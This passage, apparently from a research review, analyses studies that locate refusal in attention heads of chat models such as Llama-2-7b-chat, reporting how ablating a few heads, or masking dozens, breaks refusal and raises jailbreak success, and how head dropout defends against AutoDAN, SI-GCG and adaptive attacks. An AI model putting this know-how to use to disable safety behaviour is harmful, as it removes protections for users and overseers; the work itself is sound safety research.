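The Sahara paper compares its method's computing time with that of two established ways of finding important components: masking heads one at a time, and ACDC, an automated method for tracing which parts of a network produce a behaviour. For refusal, both would require generating a full reply after every ablation. With replies of up to 128 tokens, the paper estimates about 850 hours on one Nvidia A100 for either method, extrapolated from partial runs, against 6 hours for Sahara. The ratio of about 140 is plausible, since a 128-token reply needs 128 forward passes and Sahara's score needs one. The saving therefore comes mainly from using activations instead of replies, and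 the greedy search could also run on attack success rates given enough computing time.

### All 1,024 heads, one at a time

Zhou and colleagues also ablated each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat separately with uniform attention and measured the attack success rate on MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. This scan is in some ways better evidence than the search because it doesn't depend on the Ships score. It also tests every other head, so it is a nearly complete control for a claim about a single head.

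Most ablations had a negligible effect on the attack success rate, but ablating a small minority of heads raised it noticeably. These were the same heads on both datasets, and head 2-26 had the largest effect. The generalized Ships scores have a similar distribution, with most heads near zero and a long tail of high values.

Chance can't explain an effect of this size, even though Zhou and colleagues picked the best of 1,024 heads. Suppose that ablating a head with no role in refusal changed the replies only at random, so that the model answered each of 100 requests with probability 0.04. The probability that ablating any one of 1,024 such heads would lead the model to answer at least 15 requests is about 1%. Ablating the top-ranked head raised the number of answered requests by around 60.

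Head 2-26 is in the third of 32 layers, if layers are numbered from zero. It works on token vectors that only two layers have processed, so it is unlikely to make a finished decision to refuse. It could collect information about the request that later layers use. Any disturbance this early also spreads through all the later layers. The scan includes the other 31 heads of the same layer, so a breakdown of the attack success rates by layer would show whether early heads are generally fragile.

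Sahara doesn't always lead to one early head. *ASGuard* (2025), a study of jailbreaks that put a harmful request into the past tense, applies Sahara to the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The selected heads were spread across early and late layers.

### Blurring the attention or deleting the output

Zhou and colleagues ablated the group that Sahara selected at each size from one to five heads, using either uniform attention or output ablation. The attack success rate changed as follows.

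| Model and requests | Ablation | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, MaliciousInstruct | Uniform attention | +0.63 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +0.70 | +0.66 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, JailbreakBench | Uniform attention | +0.58 | +0.65 | +0.68 | +0.62 | +0.63 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, MaliciousInstruct | Output | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, JailbreakBench | Output | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
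| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, MaliciousInstruct | Uniform attention | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, JailbreakBench | Uniform attention | +0.24 | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.35 | +0.36 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, MaliciousInstruct | Output | +0.11 | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, JailbreakBench | Output | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

In Llama-2-7b-chat, a single head, the same for all requests, accounts for most of the effect. Ablating it with uniform attention raises the rate by 0.63 and 0.58, compared with 0.66 and 0.62 when Zhou and colleagues chose a separate head for each request. The differences of 0.03 and 0.04 are within sampling error, so choosing a head per request gained little or nothing.

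With two or more heads, a fixed group chosen for the whole dataset works better than groups chosen per request. On MaliciousInstruct, ablating two heads chosen for the whole dataset raises the rate by 0.68, compared with only 0.28 for two heads chosen per request. Scores from a single request are presumably too noisy to identify a good second head.

The effect peaks at three heads and then declines. Zhou and colleagues found from the replies that ablating too many heads makes the model produce nonsense strings, which their judge counts as failed attacks. The decline therefore doesn't mean that the model has started refusing again. It is unsurprising because Sahara looks for the heads whose removal changes the activations most, and a removal that wrecks the reply changes them a great deal. The peak is shallow. Going from one head to three adds 9 or 10 points, and going from three to five takes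 away 5 or 6, which is not much more than the standard error of a single rate with 100 requests. The paper's introduction gives 0.72 as the attack success rate after ablating the single most important head, but elsewhere the paper reports this figure for three heads, which fits the table better.

Output ablation has almost no effect in Llama-2-7b-chat. The largest of its ten values is 0.03, and three exactly match the value expected if ablation changed nothing. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their view that safety heads pick out the harmful part of a request. They attribute the weak effect to redundancy, because a component's influence may persist after its removal.

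The query-level results already fit poorly with this explanation, and the conflict is clearer here because the model refuses almost exactly as before without the head's output. The model can therefore refuse without whatever head 2-26 extracts. The blurred output itself seems to break refusal.

This could happen in at least two ways. The later layers may use the blurred output as if it were an ordinary signal, and other heads may not compensate because nothing is missing. Alternatively, the head may usually be idle, like many heads that attend mostly to the first token of the text and write almost nothing. Deleting the output of such a head changes almost nothing, while uniform attention makes it write a large vector that the later layers have never received from it. The pattern in the table fits an idle head. If head 2-26 is idle, the network would be easy to disrupt there, but the head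 would have no special role in refusal.

Two measurements would help tell these accounts apart. The size of the head's normal output on harmful requests would show whether the head is idle. Activation patching would copy the head's output on a matching harmless request into the harmful run, showing whether a realistic but wrong signal is enough to stop the refusal. The general-ability scores discussed below are some evidence against pure disruption, but they don't rule it out.

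Zhou and colleagues found very different top-ranked heads when they scored with output ablation instead of uniform attention. The output-ablation rows seem likely to use heads chosen with output ablation, in which case the table compares different heads as well as different ways of disabling them. Uniform attention also had by far the larger effect in the test with an agreeing opening, where they probably used one fixed head. This suggests that it would still have the larger effect if the table compared both methods on the same heads.

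Deleting enough outputs can break refusal. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the output of each unit by a mask of 0 or 1 and learns the masks by gradient descent, so it can search heads and neurons together. Two of the researchers, Zhenhong Zhou and Kun Wang, also worked on Ships and Sahara, and the new paper criticises heuristic searches as compute-heavy and unstable. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B, removing 3.03% of the heads (31 in a model with 1,024) and 0.79% of the neurons raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%. These models differ from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the figure doesn't separate the contribution of the heads from that of the neurons. Still, the result suggests a much more diffuse basis for refusal than one head in the third layer.

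### Vicuna

In Vicuna-7b-v1.5 the results are weaker and less consistent. Uniform attention raises the attack success rate on JailbreakBench by 0.24 to 0.41, and the increase again peaks at three heads. On MaliciousInstruct, uniform attention raises the rate by 0.09 to 0.15, and output ablation raises it slightly more on average (0.13 against 0.11).

Vicuna starts from a higher rate, 0.27 on average in the query-level experiment, so there are fewer refusals for ablation to remove, but this explains only part of the difference. If the starting rate is about the same on both datasets, an average increase of 0.11 on MaliciousInstruct means that ablation removed about one refusal in seven, compared with around two in three in Llama-2-7b-chat. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to Vicuna's relatively poor intrinsic safety, and a model with little trained refusal may lack a well-defined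 mechanism to disable. For the main claim, the sharp contrast between uniform attention and output ablation therefore depends on results from one model, since in Vicuna it holds on JailbreakBench but not on MaliciousInstruct.

### Three heads against five per cent of the weights

Zhou and colleagues compare their result for Llama-2-7b-chat with three earlier studies that located refusal in small parts of a model.

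| Method | Unit it selects | Share of parameters modified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSVD | Ranks of weight matrices | about 5% | 0.73 ± 0.03 |
| GTAC and DAP | Neurons | about 5% | 0.64 ± 0.03 |
| Layer-specific pruning | Layers | about 3% | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| Sahara, three heads | Attention heads | about 0.018% | 0.72 ± 0.05 |

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ActSVD. This method uses the model's activations on chosen data to decompose each weight matrix into ranks, simple components that add up to the matrix, and finds the ranks that matter most for a behaviour. Chen and colleagues introduce two methods that work during generation: GTAC compares neuron activations, and DAP patches them.

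The paper describes the gain in precision as three orders of magnitude. The figures in the table give a little more than two, since 5% and 3% are about 280 and 170 times 0.018%. If all four matrices of each head are counted, three heads hold about 0.09% of the parameters and the ratios fall to roughly 50 and 30. The difference is still large, but the comparison does not control for several things.

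The most important difference is the type of intervention. Rank removal and pruning delete parts of the model. The corresponding operation for heads is output ablation, which raises the attack success rate by at most 0.03 when applied to a group of one to five heads. The 0.018% is therefore the share of the network one has to disturb when blurring attention. It doesn't show that 0.018% of the network holds what the other methods find in 3 to 5%, because a small edit can stop a process that takes place mostly elsewhere.

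The prompts may also differ. According to Zhou and colleagues, one of the settings Wei and colleagues used includes a system prompt and the official chat markers, while Chen and colleagues gave the model the bare request. Zhou and colleagues used a plain query-and-answer layout. In Llama-2-7b-chat, switching to the official format roughly halved the effect of ablating the safety head, a larger difference than any in the table.

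Sahara's score also doesn't measure general ability. Two interventions with equal attack success rates aren't equivalent if one does more harm to the rest of the model. To account for this, Wei and colleagues use orthogonal projection to separate ranks that matter for safety from ranks that matter for ordinary usefulness, and their sparse regions are what remains after that separation. Sahara has no such step because it computes its score only on harmful requests. A head that the model needs for every kind of text could therefore get a high score, and only a separate test would reveal the problem.

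### Attention weights from the base model

To find out where the safety function of attention comes from, Zhou and colleagues also loaded the base model's attention parameters into the chat model and kept all its other parameters. The hybrid refused harmful requests nearly as reliably as the original chat model. They conclude that the safety effect of attention comes mainly from pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to continue text. They also found that Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna share many top-ranked heads, which is consistent with this conclusion.

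The experiment is good evidence that refusal doesn't need the changes that safety training made to the attention weights. The other trained parameters, mostly in the MLPs, are enough to produce refusals when combined with the attention weights from before that training. This would make sense if heads such as 2-26 do a general job, like gathering information about the topic of a request, and the trained MLPs respond to the result. The experiment doesn't establish that the base model's attention already contains a safety mechanism. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the base and chat versions of a head may behave almost identically whatever their function.

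Reverting all 1,024 heads to their state before safety training reduces refusal much less than flattening the attention of head 2-26 alone. So ablating head 2-26 destroys something that safety training didn't put there.

The hybrid result is somewhat uncertain because a model assembled from two sets of weights could produce short or repetitive replies, which the judge's filters count as harmless. Checking that the hybrid writes coherent refusals and still answers harmless questions would rule this out. If flattening head 2-26 in the hybrid stopped the refusals, the base model's version of the head would be as important as the chat model's. Putting the chat model's attention weights into the base model would also show whether those weights can produce any refusals on their own.

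### General ability after ablation

Zhou and colleagues tested whether ablation damages the model in general by running Llama-2-7b-chat, with its safety heads ablated, on five standard tasks without examples in the prompt. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage. In RTE the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in WinoGrande it decides what an ambiguous word refers to. ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA consist of multiple-choice questions in school-level science. They report little loss on these tasks and conclude that the heads are primarily responsible for safety. They reached a similar conclusion when they replaced a head's parameters with the mean over all heads.

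The baselines were two pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, which delete weights to make a model smaller while preserving as much of its ability as possible. Models typically scored higher after uniform-attention ablation than after pruning, while their scores after output ablation were closer to those of the pruned models.

This is the study's best evidence that uniform attention does not simply damage the whole network. The ablation with by far the larger effect on refusal has the smaller effect on ability, whereas general damage would produce the reverse. The result also agrees with the scan, in which the same operation on most other heads changed little.

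The tests are lenient, however. Pruning removes a substantial share of a model's weights, so it is a weak comparison for a change to one or a few heads. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers would be a better one. In all five tasks, the model chooses between a few given answers, and three of the tasks have only two, so guessing gets about half of those questions right. A model can do well on these tasks and still fail partway through a long reply, and the attack success rate depends on replies of up to 128 tokens. Zhou and colleagues saw such failures in the nonsense strings after larger ablations and in the replies that repeated the system prompt.

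The right test would have the ablated model write long answers to harmless requests, in the same format as the harmful ones, and have a judge rate them for coherence and relevance. If those answers stayed good while refusals disappeared, general damage would be a much less likely explanation. Models also vary in how much ablation they tolerate. *ASGuard* cites findings that small models such as Phi-3-mini are too sensitive for interventions on their attention heads, so even if Llama-2-7b-chat passed, the test would need repeating in each new model.

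## Ranking heads by how strongly they write refusal

Zhou and colleagues' scores measure how much a model changes when a head is ablated, but not whether the change is towards compliance. Another way to rank heads is by how much of each head's output lies along the refusal direction. This requires a single pass through the model for all heads, whereas the query-level Ships score requires a separate pass for each one.

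### Six heads that could trigger refusal

Arditi and Obeso (2023), in *Refusal mechanisms*, linked refusal to particular heads of Llama-2-7b-chat about six months before the paper on the refusal direction appeared. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, all of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", so that only the object differed. They measured refusal as the gap between the model's raw scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" as the next token. Then they copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones to see which activations produced a refusal.

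Arditi and Obeso unexpectedly found one strong signal at the first token of the marker that closes the user's message. Most of it came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, six of which passed their threshold. When they copied only the outputs of those six heads into a request for a pie recipe, the model offered to help but warned that it could not recommend illegal ingredients. Doubling the copied outputs made it refuse outright.

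For each of the six heads, they subtracted its average output on harmless prompts from its average output on harmful ones. The six vectors were similar, so they averaged them and called the result the refusal direction. Adding this vector at the same token made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it could suppress refusal of harmful ones. Arditi reported in the comments that the model still refused strongly after the heads were ablated, so these heads were sufficient to trigger refusal but not necessary for it.

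Adewuyi, in *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, tried the same steps on two Gemma 2 models and got weaker results. A direction built from the heads had no useful effect in the 2-billion-parameter model. In the 9-billion-parameter model it induced refusal only when multiplied by more than 26, far beyond what the heads normally write. A direction taken from the whole residual stream worked in both models. This is a small experiment on a personal blog, but it suggests that a few heads may write much less of the refusal signal in some models than in Llama-2-7b-chat.

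In their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from the whole residual stream, then projected each head's output onto it to find the heads that contribute most. They did this only in Qwen 1.8B Chat, where they studied how a single adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model comply when added to a request, weakens the top eight heads. They did not ablate these heads in that analysis, so it could not show whether refusal depends on them.

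### The projection score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, turned the projection into a ranking and ablated the heads at the top. For a harmful prompt $p$, let $O_h^{(p)}$ be the vector that head $h$ writes at the last token of the prompt, and let $r$ be the refusal direction. The score is

$$s_h^{(p)} = \frac{\left|\,O_h^{(p)} \cdot r\,\right|}{\lVert r \rVert} .$$

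Without the absolute value, this is the length of the head's output along the refusal direction, with a sign that shows whether the head writes towards refusal or against it. These signed lengths add up. The residual stream at the last token, $x$, is the sum of the token's initial vector $e$, the outputs of all heads and the outputs $m_l$ of all MLPs, so

$$\frac{x \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert} = \frac{e \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert} + \sum_h \frac{O_h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert} + \sum_l \frac{m_l \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert} .$$

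The signed projection is therefore a head's exact share of the refusal signal at that token. Taking the absolute value breaks this property. Suppose a model has four heads and a two-dimensional residual stream, and its refusal direction is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Head | Output | Signed projection | Huang and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | (−2, −1.5) | −2.4 | 2.4 |
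| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0.6, 0.8) | +1.0 | 1.0 |

Head C writes the longest vector, but that vector is perpendicular to the refusal direction, so its score is zero. The signed projections of the four heads add up to 0.6. The ranking ignores sign, so head B ranks first although it writes against refusal, and removing it raises the total to 3.0. Removing the top two heads, B and A, leaves 1.0, which is still more than the original 0.6. If the ranking kept the sign, head A would be removed first, bringing the total down to −1.4.

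### Heads that write against refusal

This matters only if real models contain heads like B with large projections, and there is some evidence that real models have heads that work against refusal. Head 13-17 of Llama-2-7b-chat is one of the heads whose removal made jailbreak prompts less successful in tests by Deng and colleagues. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of reasoning models, also describes heads that push towards compliance. The study's score keeps the sign because it is calculated by feeding each head's contribution to a classifier trained to recognise refusal.

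Huang and colleagues don't report how many of their top-ranked heads had negative projections. If some did, masking those heads made refusal harder to disable, and choosing heads by signed projection could have disabled it with fewer. Ranking without the sign therefore probably makes refusal look less concentrated in their results than it is. It also makes the label "safety-critical" unreliable for any single head on their list.

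Keeping the sign would still leave a problem, because the score uses only harmful prompts. A head that writes +2 on every prompt gets a higher score than one that writes +0.8 on harmful prompts and nothing on harmless ones, though only the second head's output depends on whether the prompt is harmful. Arditi and Obeso avoided this in 2023 by subtracting each head's average output on harmless prompts. This subtraction can reverse the sign of the score. A head that writes −1 on harmful prompts and −3 on harmless ones gets a score of +2, but setting its output to zero on a harmful prompt would strengthen refusal.

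The score also covers only what a head writes directly along the refusal direction. A head in an early layer could have a projection close to zero and still pass information about the request to later components that write the refusal. Heads in late layers, by contrast, may score highly because the vectors there are often larger. Huang and colleagues list the top eight heads for one example prompt in each model, and in Qwen2-7B-Instruct seven of the eight are in the last layer (heads 27-7 to 27-13).

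The results for those seven heads are probably not independent. In Qwen2-7B, each layer's 28 heads are divided into four groups of seven, and the heads in a group share keys and values. Heads 7 to 13 form one of these groups, so a large value vector there would enter the outputs of all seven. These heads also act just before the model converts the residual stream into a prediction, so hardly any later computation can use what they write.

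### Masking up to 200 heads

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They computed each model's refusal direction with the published code of Arditi and colleagues. For each request, they scored all heads and ablated the highest-ranked ones by masking their outputs. The model then wrote up to 512 tokens without a system prompt, always choosing the most probable token. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, judged the replies. The paper's harmfulness rate is the share of replies labelled unsafe, so it corresponds to an attack success rate.

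The method selects heads separately for each request and tests them on that same request, as in the query-level experiment of Zhou and colleagues. Huang and colleagues argue that, because of this separate selection, it does no harm if some test requests were also used to compute the refusal direction. This is reasonable for the direction, which is an average over many prompts. But the resulting curves don't show the effect of one fixed set of heads.

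The paper plots the curves but does not tabulate them. Masking a moderate number of heads raised the harmfulness rate substantially. The curves stop at 200 heads because the replies became very short or incoherent around that point. The example replies come from Qwen with 20 masked heads, Llama-2 and Qwen-2 with 40, and Llama-3 with 50. They are fluent and on topic (Llama-2, asked for a panic-inducing fake news story, writes about an alien invasion), so the models can still write coherently in at least some cases with this many heads masked. With 50 requests, each request moves a rate by 2 points, and a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

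Llama-2's top-ranked heads were fairly consistent across requests. Heads 12-0, 12-1, 16-0 and 16-30 ranked among the top 50 for all 50 requests, and most of the other frequent heads were in the middle to upper layers. But these four aren't necessarily the strongest heads for a given request. In the paper's worked example for Llama-2, the top eight are 13-4, 10-26, 15-30, 16-15, 26-4, 15-31, 13-28 and 12-1, which include only one of the four. A head that writes the same vector on all text would also recur for every harmful request, so repeating the count on harmless requests would show which heads respond to harm.

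Huang and colleagues counted the replies in which Qwen apologised and said that it wasn't sure what the user meant. There were none with 0 or 50 heads masked, but the share rose to 4% with 100 masked, 36% with 150 and 46% (23 of 50) with 200. For one request, Qwen refused when intact, complied when 50 or 100 heads were masked, and asked for clarification when 150 or 200 were.

Huang and colleagues interpret these replies as uncertainty or incoherence rather than a recovery of refusal, which seems right. But a classifier would count a request for clarification as safe, so Qwen's harmfulness rate at 200 heads could not exceed about 54%. A keyword judge would count these replies as refusals because they begin with "I'm sorry". A drop in the curve at high head counts would therefore be weak evidence that the model still recognises harm.

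The drift also suggests that masking gradually damages the model's understanding of the request. The score depends on what a head writes at one token, but masking removes whatever else the head does during the reply. If Qwen with 150 masked heads gave the same confused reply to harmless questions, general damage would explain the pattern. Huang and colleagues did not report general-ability scores for the masked models, so it is unclear how early the damage begins.

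### Whether 50 heads are a few

Fifty heads are 4.9% of the 1,024 in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen, and 6.4% of the 784 in Qwen-2. In Llama-2-7b-chat they hold about 1.6% of the parameters, which is proportionally much closer to the 3 to 5% that earlier pruning methods removed than to the 0.09% in the three heads that Zhou and colleagues ablated. Masking 200 heads covers about a fifth of the heads in three of the models and a quarter in Qwen-2, so "a few" in the title understates the number of heads masked at either setting.

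The two studies agree more than their main claims suggest. Zhou and colleagues deleted the outputs of up to five heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, which barely affected refusal. Huang and colleagues also deleted head outputs, but their example for the same model uses 40 heads. Although the two methods choose different heads, a plausible reading is that this model's refusal survives losing a handful of head outputs but not several dozen.

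Huang and colleagues also don't report a control that masks random heads. If masking 50 random heads from the same layers also produced many harmful replies, their result would only show that refusal is sensitive to losing one head in twenty. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating most heads one at a time has little effect, but that doesn't show what happens when 50 are ablated at once.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looks for a direction shared by refusals of unsafe requests and refusals of requests the model lacks the knowledge to answer. It ranks heads by how well the vectors they write align with this direction. In fine-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, ablating the top five heads reduced the activations' projection on the direction more than ablating random heads did.

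This comparison supports the ranking only weakly. The heads were selected because they write along the direction, so removing them should shrink the projection almost by construction. Checking whether the model then stops refusing is more useful, though according to the study, the result does not establish a complete causal circuit. The selected heads were concentrated in the last fifth of the layers in the Llama and Qwen versions, but spread from about an eighth to three fifths of the way through the layers in Gemma.

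### Attention head dropout

A reader of *Refusal mechanisms* asked why a model would use six heads for refusal when one would be enough, and wondered whether dropout during training had encouraged redundancy. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Huang and colleagues applied it to whole attention heads to try to spread refusal over more of them, a method they call attention head-level dropout.

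In each layer, before the output matrix combines the heads, the method draws a random number $M_h$ for each head: 0 with probability $\beta$ and 1 otherwise. It then divides by $1-\beta$ and multiplies the head's result by the outcome:

$$\tilde{h} = \frac{M_h}{1-\beta}\, h, \qquad M_h \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-\beta).$$

The division keeps a head's average output unchanged. With $\beta = 0.5$, a head contributes nothing half the time and twice its usual output the other half. Each draw applies to every token and every example in a training batch. The method switches off the dropout after training.

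An example with four heads and $\beta = 0.5$ shows why training favours redundancy. If one head writes 2 units along the refusal direction and the others write nothing, the total is 4 in half of the training passes and 0 in the rest. If each head writes 0.5, the total is 0 only when all four drop out, which happens in one pass in sixteen. Both arrangements write 2 units on average, but a model with the single strong head fails to refuse far more often, so training pushes it towards the even arrangement.

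Huang and colleagues could not repeat the models' original safety training, so they fine-tuned the finished models. They collected each model's own replies to 256 harmful instructions and to a set of harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The fine-tuning minimised

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{D_H}\!\left[-\log \pi_{0.5}(y \mid x)\right] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}_{D_B}\!\left[-\log \pi_{0}(y \mid x)\right],$$

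where $D_H$ and $D_B$ are the harmful and harmless sets, $y$ is the model's original reply to instruction $x$, and the subscript of $\pi$ is the dropout rate. The model thus learned to reproduce its replies to harmful instructions with half its heads missing, and its replies to harmless ones with all heads present. They applied the dropout to every layer, because choosing layers from the head rankings might tie the method to one model. They chose a high rate because lower ones, 0.1 and 0.3, could lead to overfitting and a marked loss of general ability.

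When they computed new refusal directions and repeated the masking, the harmfulness rate rose much more gradually with the number of masked heads. They conclude that refusal had become more evenly distributed. But dropout occurred only on harmful instructions during fine-tuning, so a model could instead have learned to treat missing heads as a cue to refuse. It would then refuse when heads were masked, even if only a few heads normally produce refusal. Asking the fine-tuned models harmless questions with 50 heads masked would test this. The paper's test of excessive refusal used models with no heads masked, so it can't rule this explanation out.

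The jailbreak results don't have this weakness because no heads were ablated in those tests. Huang and colleagues ran three attacks, one of them in two versions. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, SI-GCG optimises a suffix, and the Adaptive attack combines random search with the model's token probabilities. The table gives the harmfulness rate (%) before and after fine-tuning.

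| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen-2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

These reductions are far larger than sampling error, but part of the gain may come from the extra training on refusals rather than from the dropout. The paper doesn't report a control with the same fine-tuning and a dropout rate of zero. The extra training might have little effect on its own, because the model already gives the target replies, but ten passes over 256 harmful instructions could still strengthen refusal. Huang and colleagues also ran the attacks from their published code, and an attacker who adapted the method to the dropout training might do better.

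General ability fell slightly. Across seven benchmarks and four models, the score fell in 18 of 28 comparisons, rose in nine and stayed the same in one. Most changes were within about one point, including a loss of roughly a point for three of the four models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The largest fall was in Llama-2, from 44.2 to 41.7 on the science questions of ARC. Huang and colleagues can't tell whether such losses come from the dropout or from relying on Alpaca alone to preserve ability.

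They also checked whether the models resisted jailbreaks by refusing more requests overall. On OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, fine-tuning raised Llama-2's refusal rate from 79.1% to 81.1% and slightly lowered the rates of the other three models. A general increase in refusals therefore can't explain the drop in successful attacks. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks still succeeded most often against Qwen-2, which refused only 14.5% of these harmless requests before fine-tuning and 13.3% after.

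## Heads that detect harm and heads that produce refusal

Ranking heads by how much they write along the refusal direction can miss early heads that only gather information about the request, so some researchers have looked separately for two kinds of head. Detection heads respond to harm in the request, and refusal heads write the refusal signal while the model answers.

Models seem to represent harm and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), in which Zhao and colleagues distinguished the two directions, also reports how much refusal depends on the template tokens after the instruction. Without those tokens, the refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes the same separation in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model,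 which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks. At every layer, the change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. In such a model, a head that wrote only along the harm direction would have a refusal projection close to zero.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, assigned the roles of detecting harm and producing refusal to particular heads and tested whether one group drives the other. The paper grew out of their 2025 workshop paper, *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, which introduced the two kinds of heads. The newer paper adds a stage of MLP neurons, which they call safety neurons, between the detection heads and the refusal heads. They tested six chat models: Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Guanaco-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.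 Guanaco responded safely to only 64% of plain harmful requests, compared with 99% or 100% for the others.

### Pairs of prompts that differ in one word

Chu and colleagues used 51 pairs of prompts to find the heads. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to make a bomb from everyday items and the second asks how to make a model. The prompts in a pair have the same length, so their tokens line up. Let $a_{\ell,h}(x,t)$ be the attention weight that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to token $t$ when it computes its output at the last token of prompt $x$. If $T$ is the set of positions where a harmful prompt $p$ and its neutral partner $q$ differ, the detection score is

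$$D_{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} a_{\ell,h}(p,t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} a_{\ell,h}(q,t),$$

averaged over all pairs. A head that gives "bomb" a weight of 0.30 and "model" a weight of 0.05 scores 0.25 on this pair. Another head that gives both words 0.40 scores zero, although it attends to the harmful word more. The heads with the largest positive scores are the detection heads, and most of them lie in early and middle layers.

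The score measures where a head attends but not what it writes. The second head in the example scores zero, yet it may carry the word's identity to the last token, where later layers can recognise it as harmful. Heads that respond to something other than harm can also score highly. If the harmful words tend to be rarer or more striking than their replacements, a head that attends more to striking words will rank highly. Because the score uses attention from the last token only, it also misses a head that collects information about harm at an earlier token.

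Chu and colleagues argue that only heads can locate the harmful word, because an MLP neuron works at a single position and can't compare tokens. But a neuron at the position of "bomb" receives the vector for that word and could respond to it without comparing tokens. The detection heads may therefore carry information about harm that MLPs have already computed.

### Scoring heads while the model answers

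To find refusal heads, Chu and colleagues had the models answer both prompts of each pair. The harmful prompt typically gets a refusal and the neutral one a helpful answer. For each layer, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens of an answer, subtracted the neutral average from the harmful one, and averaged the difference over the pairs. The result is a refusal direction $d_\ell$ for that layer. If $o_{\ell,h}(y)$ is the average vector that the head writes over the tokens of answer $y$, its refusal score is

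$$c_{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}_{y_{\text{harm}}}\big[\, o_{\ell,h}(y_{\text{harm}}) \cdot d_\ell \,\big].$$

Unlike the score of Huang and colleagues, this one keeps its sign, so the list excludes heads that write against refusal. It also covers the whole answer rather than one token before it. The drawback is that a refusal and a set of instructions differ in tone, length and subject as well as in the decision to refuse, and $d_\ell$ contains all of these differences. A head that helps to word an apology after it has begun can therefore score as highly as one that causes the apology.

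The formula also doesn't divide by the length of $d_\ell$, so heads in late layers get higher scores if $d_\ell$ grows with depth. Suppose two heads each write 0.5 units along the refusal direction, one in a layer where $d_\ell$ has length 2 and the other in a layer where it has length 20. Their scores are 1 and 10. In the model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the change in activations that accompanies refusal had a length of 2.2 at layer 4 and 81.7 at layer 18. The scoring may therefore partly explain the finding that refusal heads sit late in the network.

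### Zeroing the detection heads

Chu and colleagues then zeroed the highest-scoring detection heads, in sets of 1%, 3% and 5% of all heads (about 10, 31 and 51 in a model with 1,024), and measured how much the refusal heads still wrote along the refusal direction. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random heads, excluding the refusal heads, and averaged over ten draws. In all six models, the refusal heads' contribution fell steadily as they zeroed more detection heads, while zeroing random heads barely changed it. Zeroing safety neurons lowered it even more.

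The test measures the activity of the refusal heads, so it doesn't show that any model stopped refusing. The control is also weak, because a head can only influence later layers. Detection heads lie mostly in the first two thirds or so of the network, where their output can reach the refusal heads, but many of the random heads lie too late to affect most refusal heads. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the detection heads would make the comparison fair. More than ten random draws would also help, since ten can't give a p-value below about 0.09.

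### Swapping the detection heads' output

Detection heads and refusal heads could also be active together just because both respond to something earlier in the network. To test this, Chu and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the harmful prompt but gave the detection heads the output they had produced on the neutral prompt, then did the reverse. Let $R_{\text{harm}}$ and $R_{\text{neut}}$ be the refusal heads' contribution in the two ordinary runs. The share of the gap that the swap explains is

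$$\text{forward} = \frac{R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{harm} \leftarrow \text{neut}}}{R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{neut}}}, \qquad \text{backward} = \frac{R_{\text{neut} \leftarrow \text{harm}} - R_{\text{neut}}}{R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{neut}}} .$$

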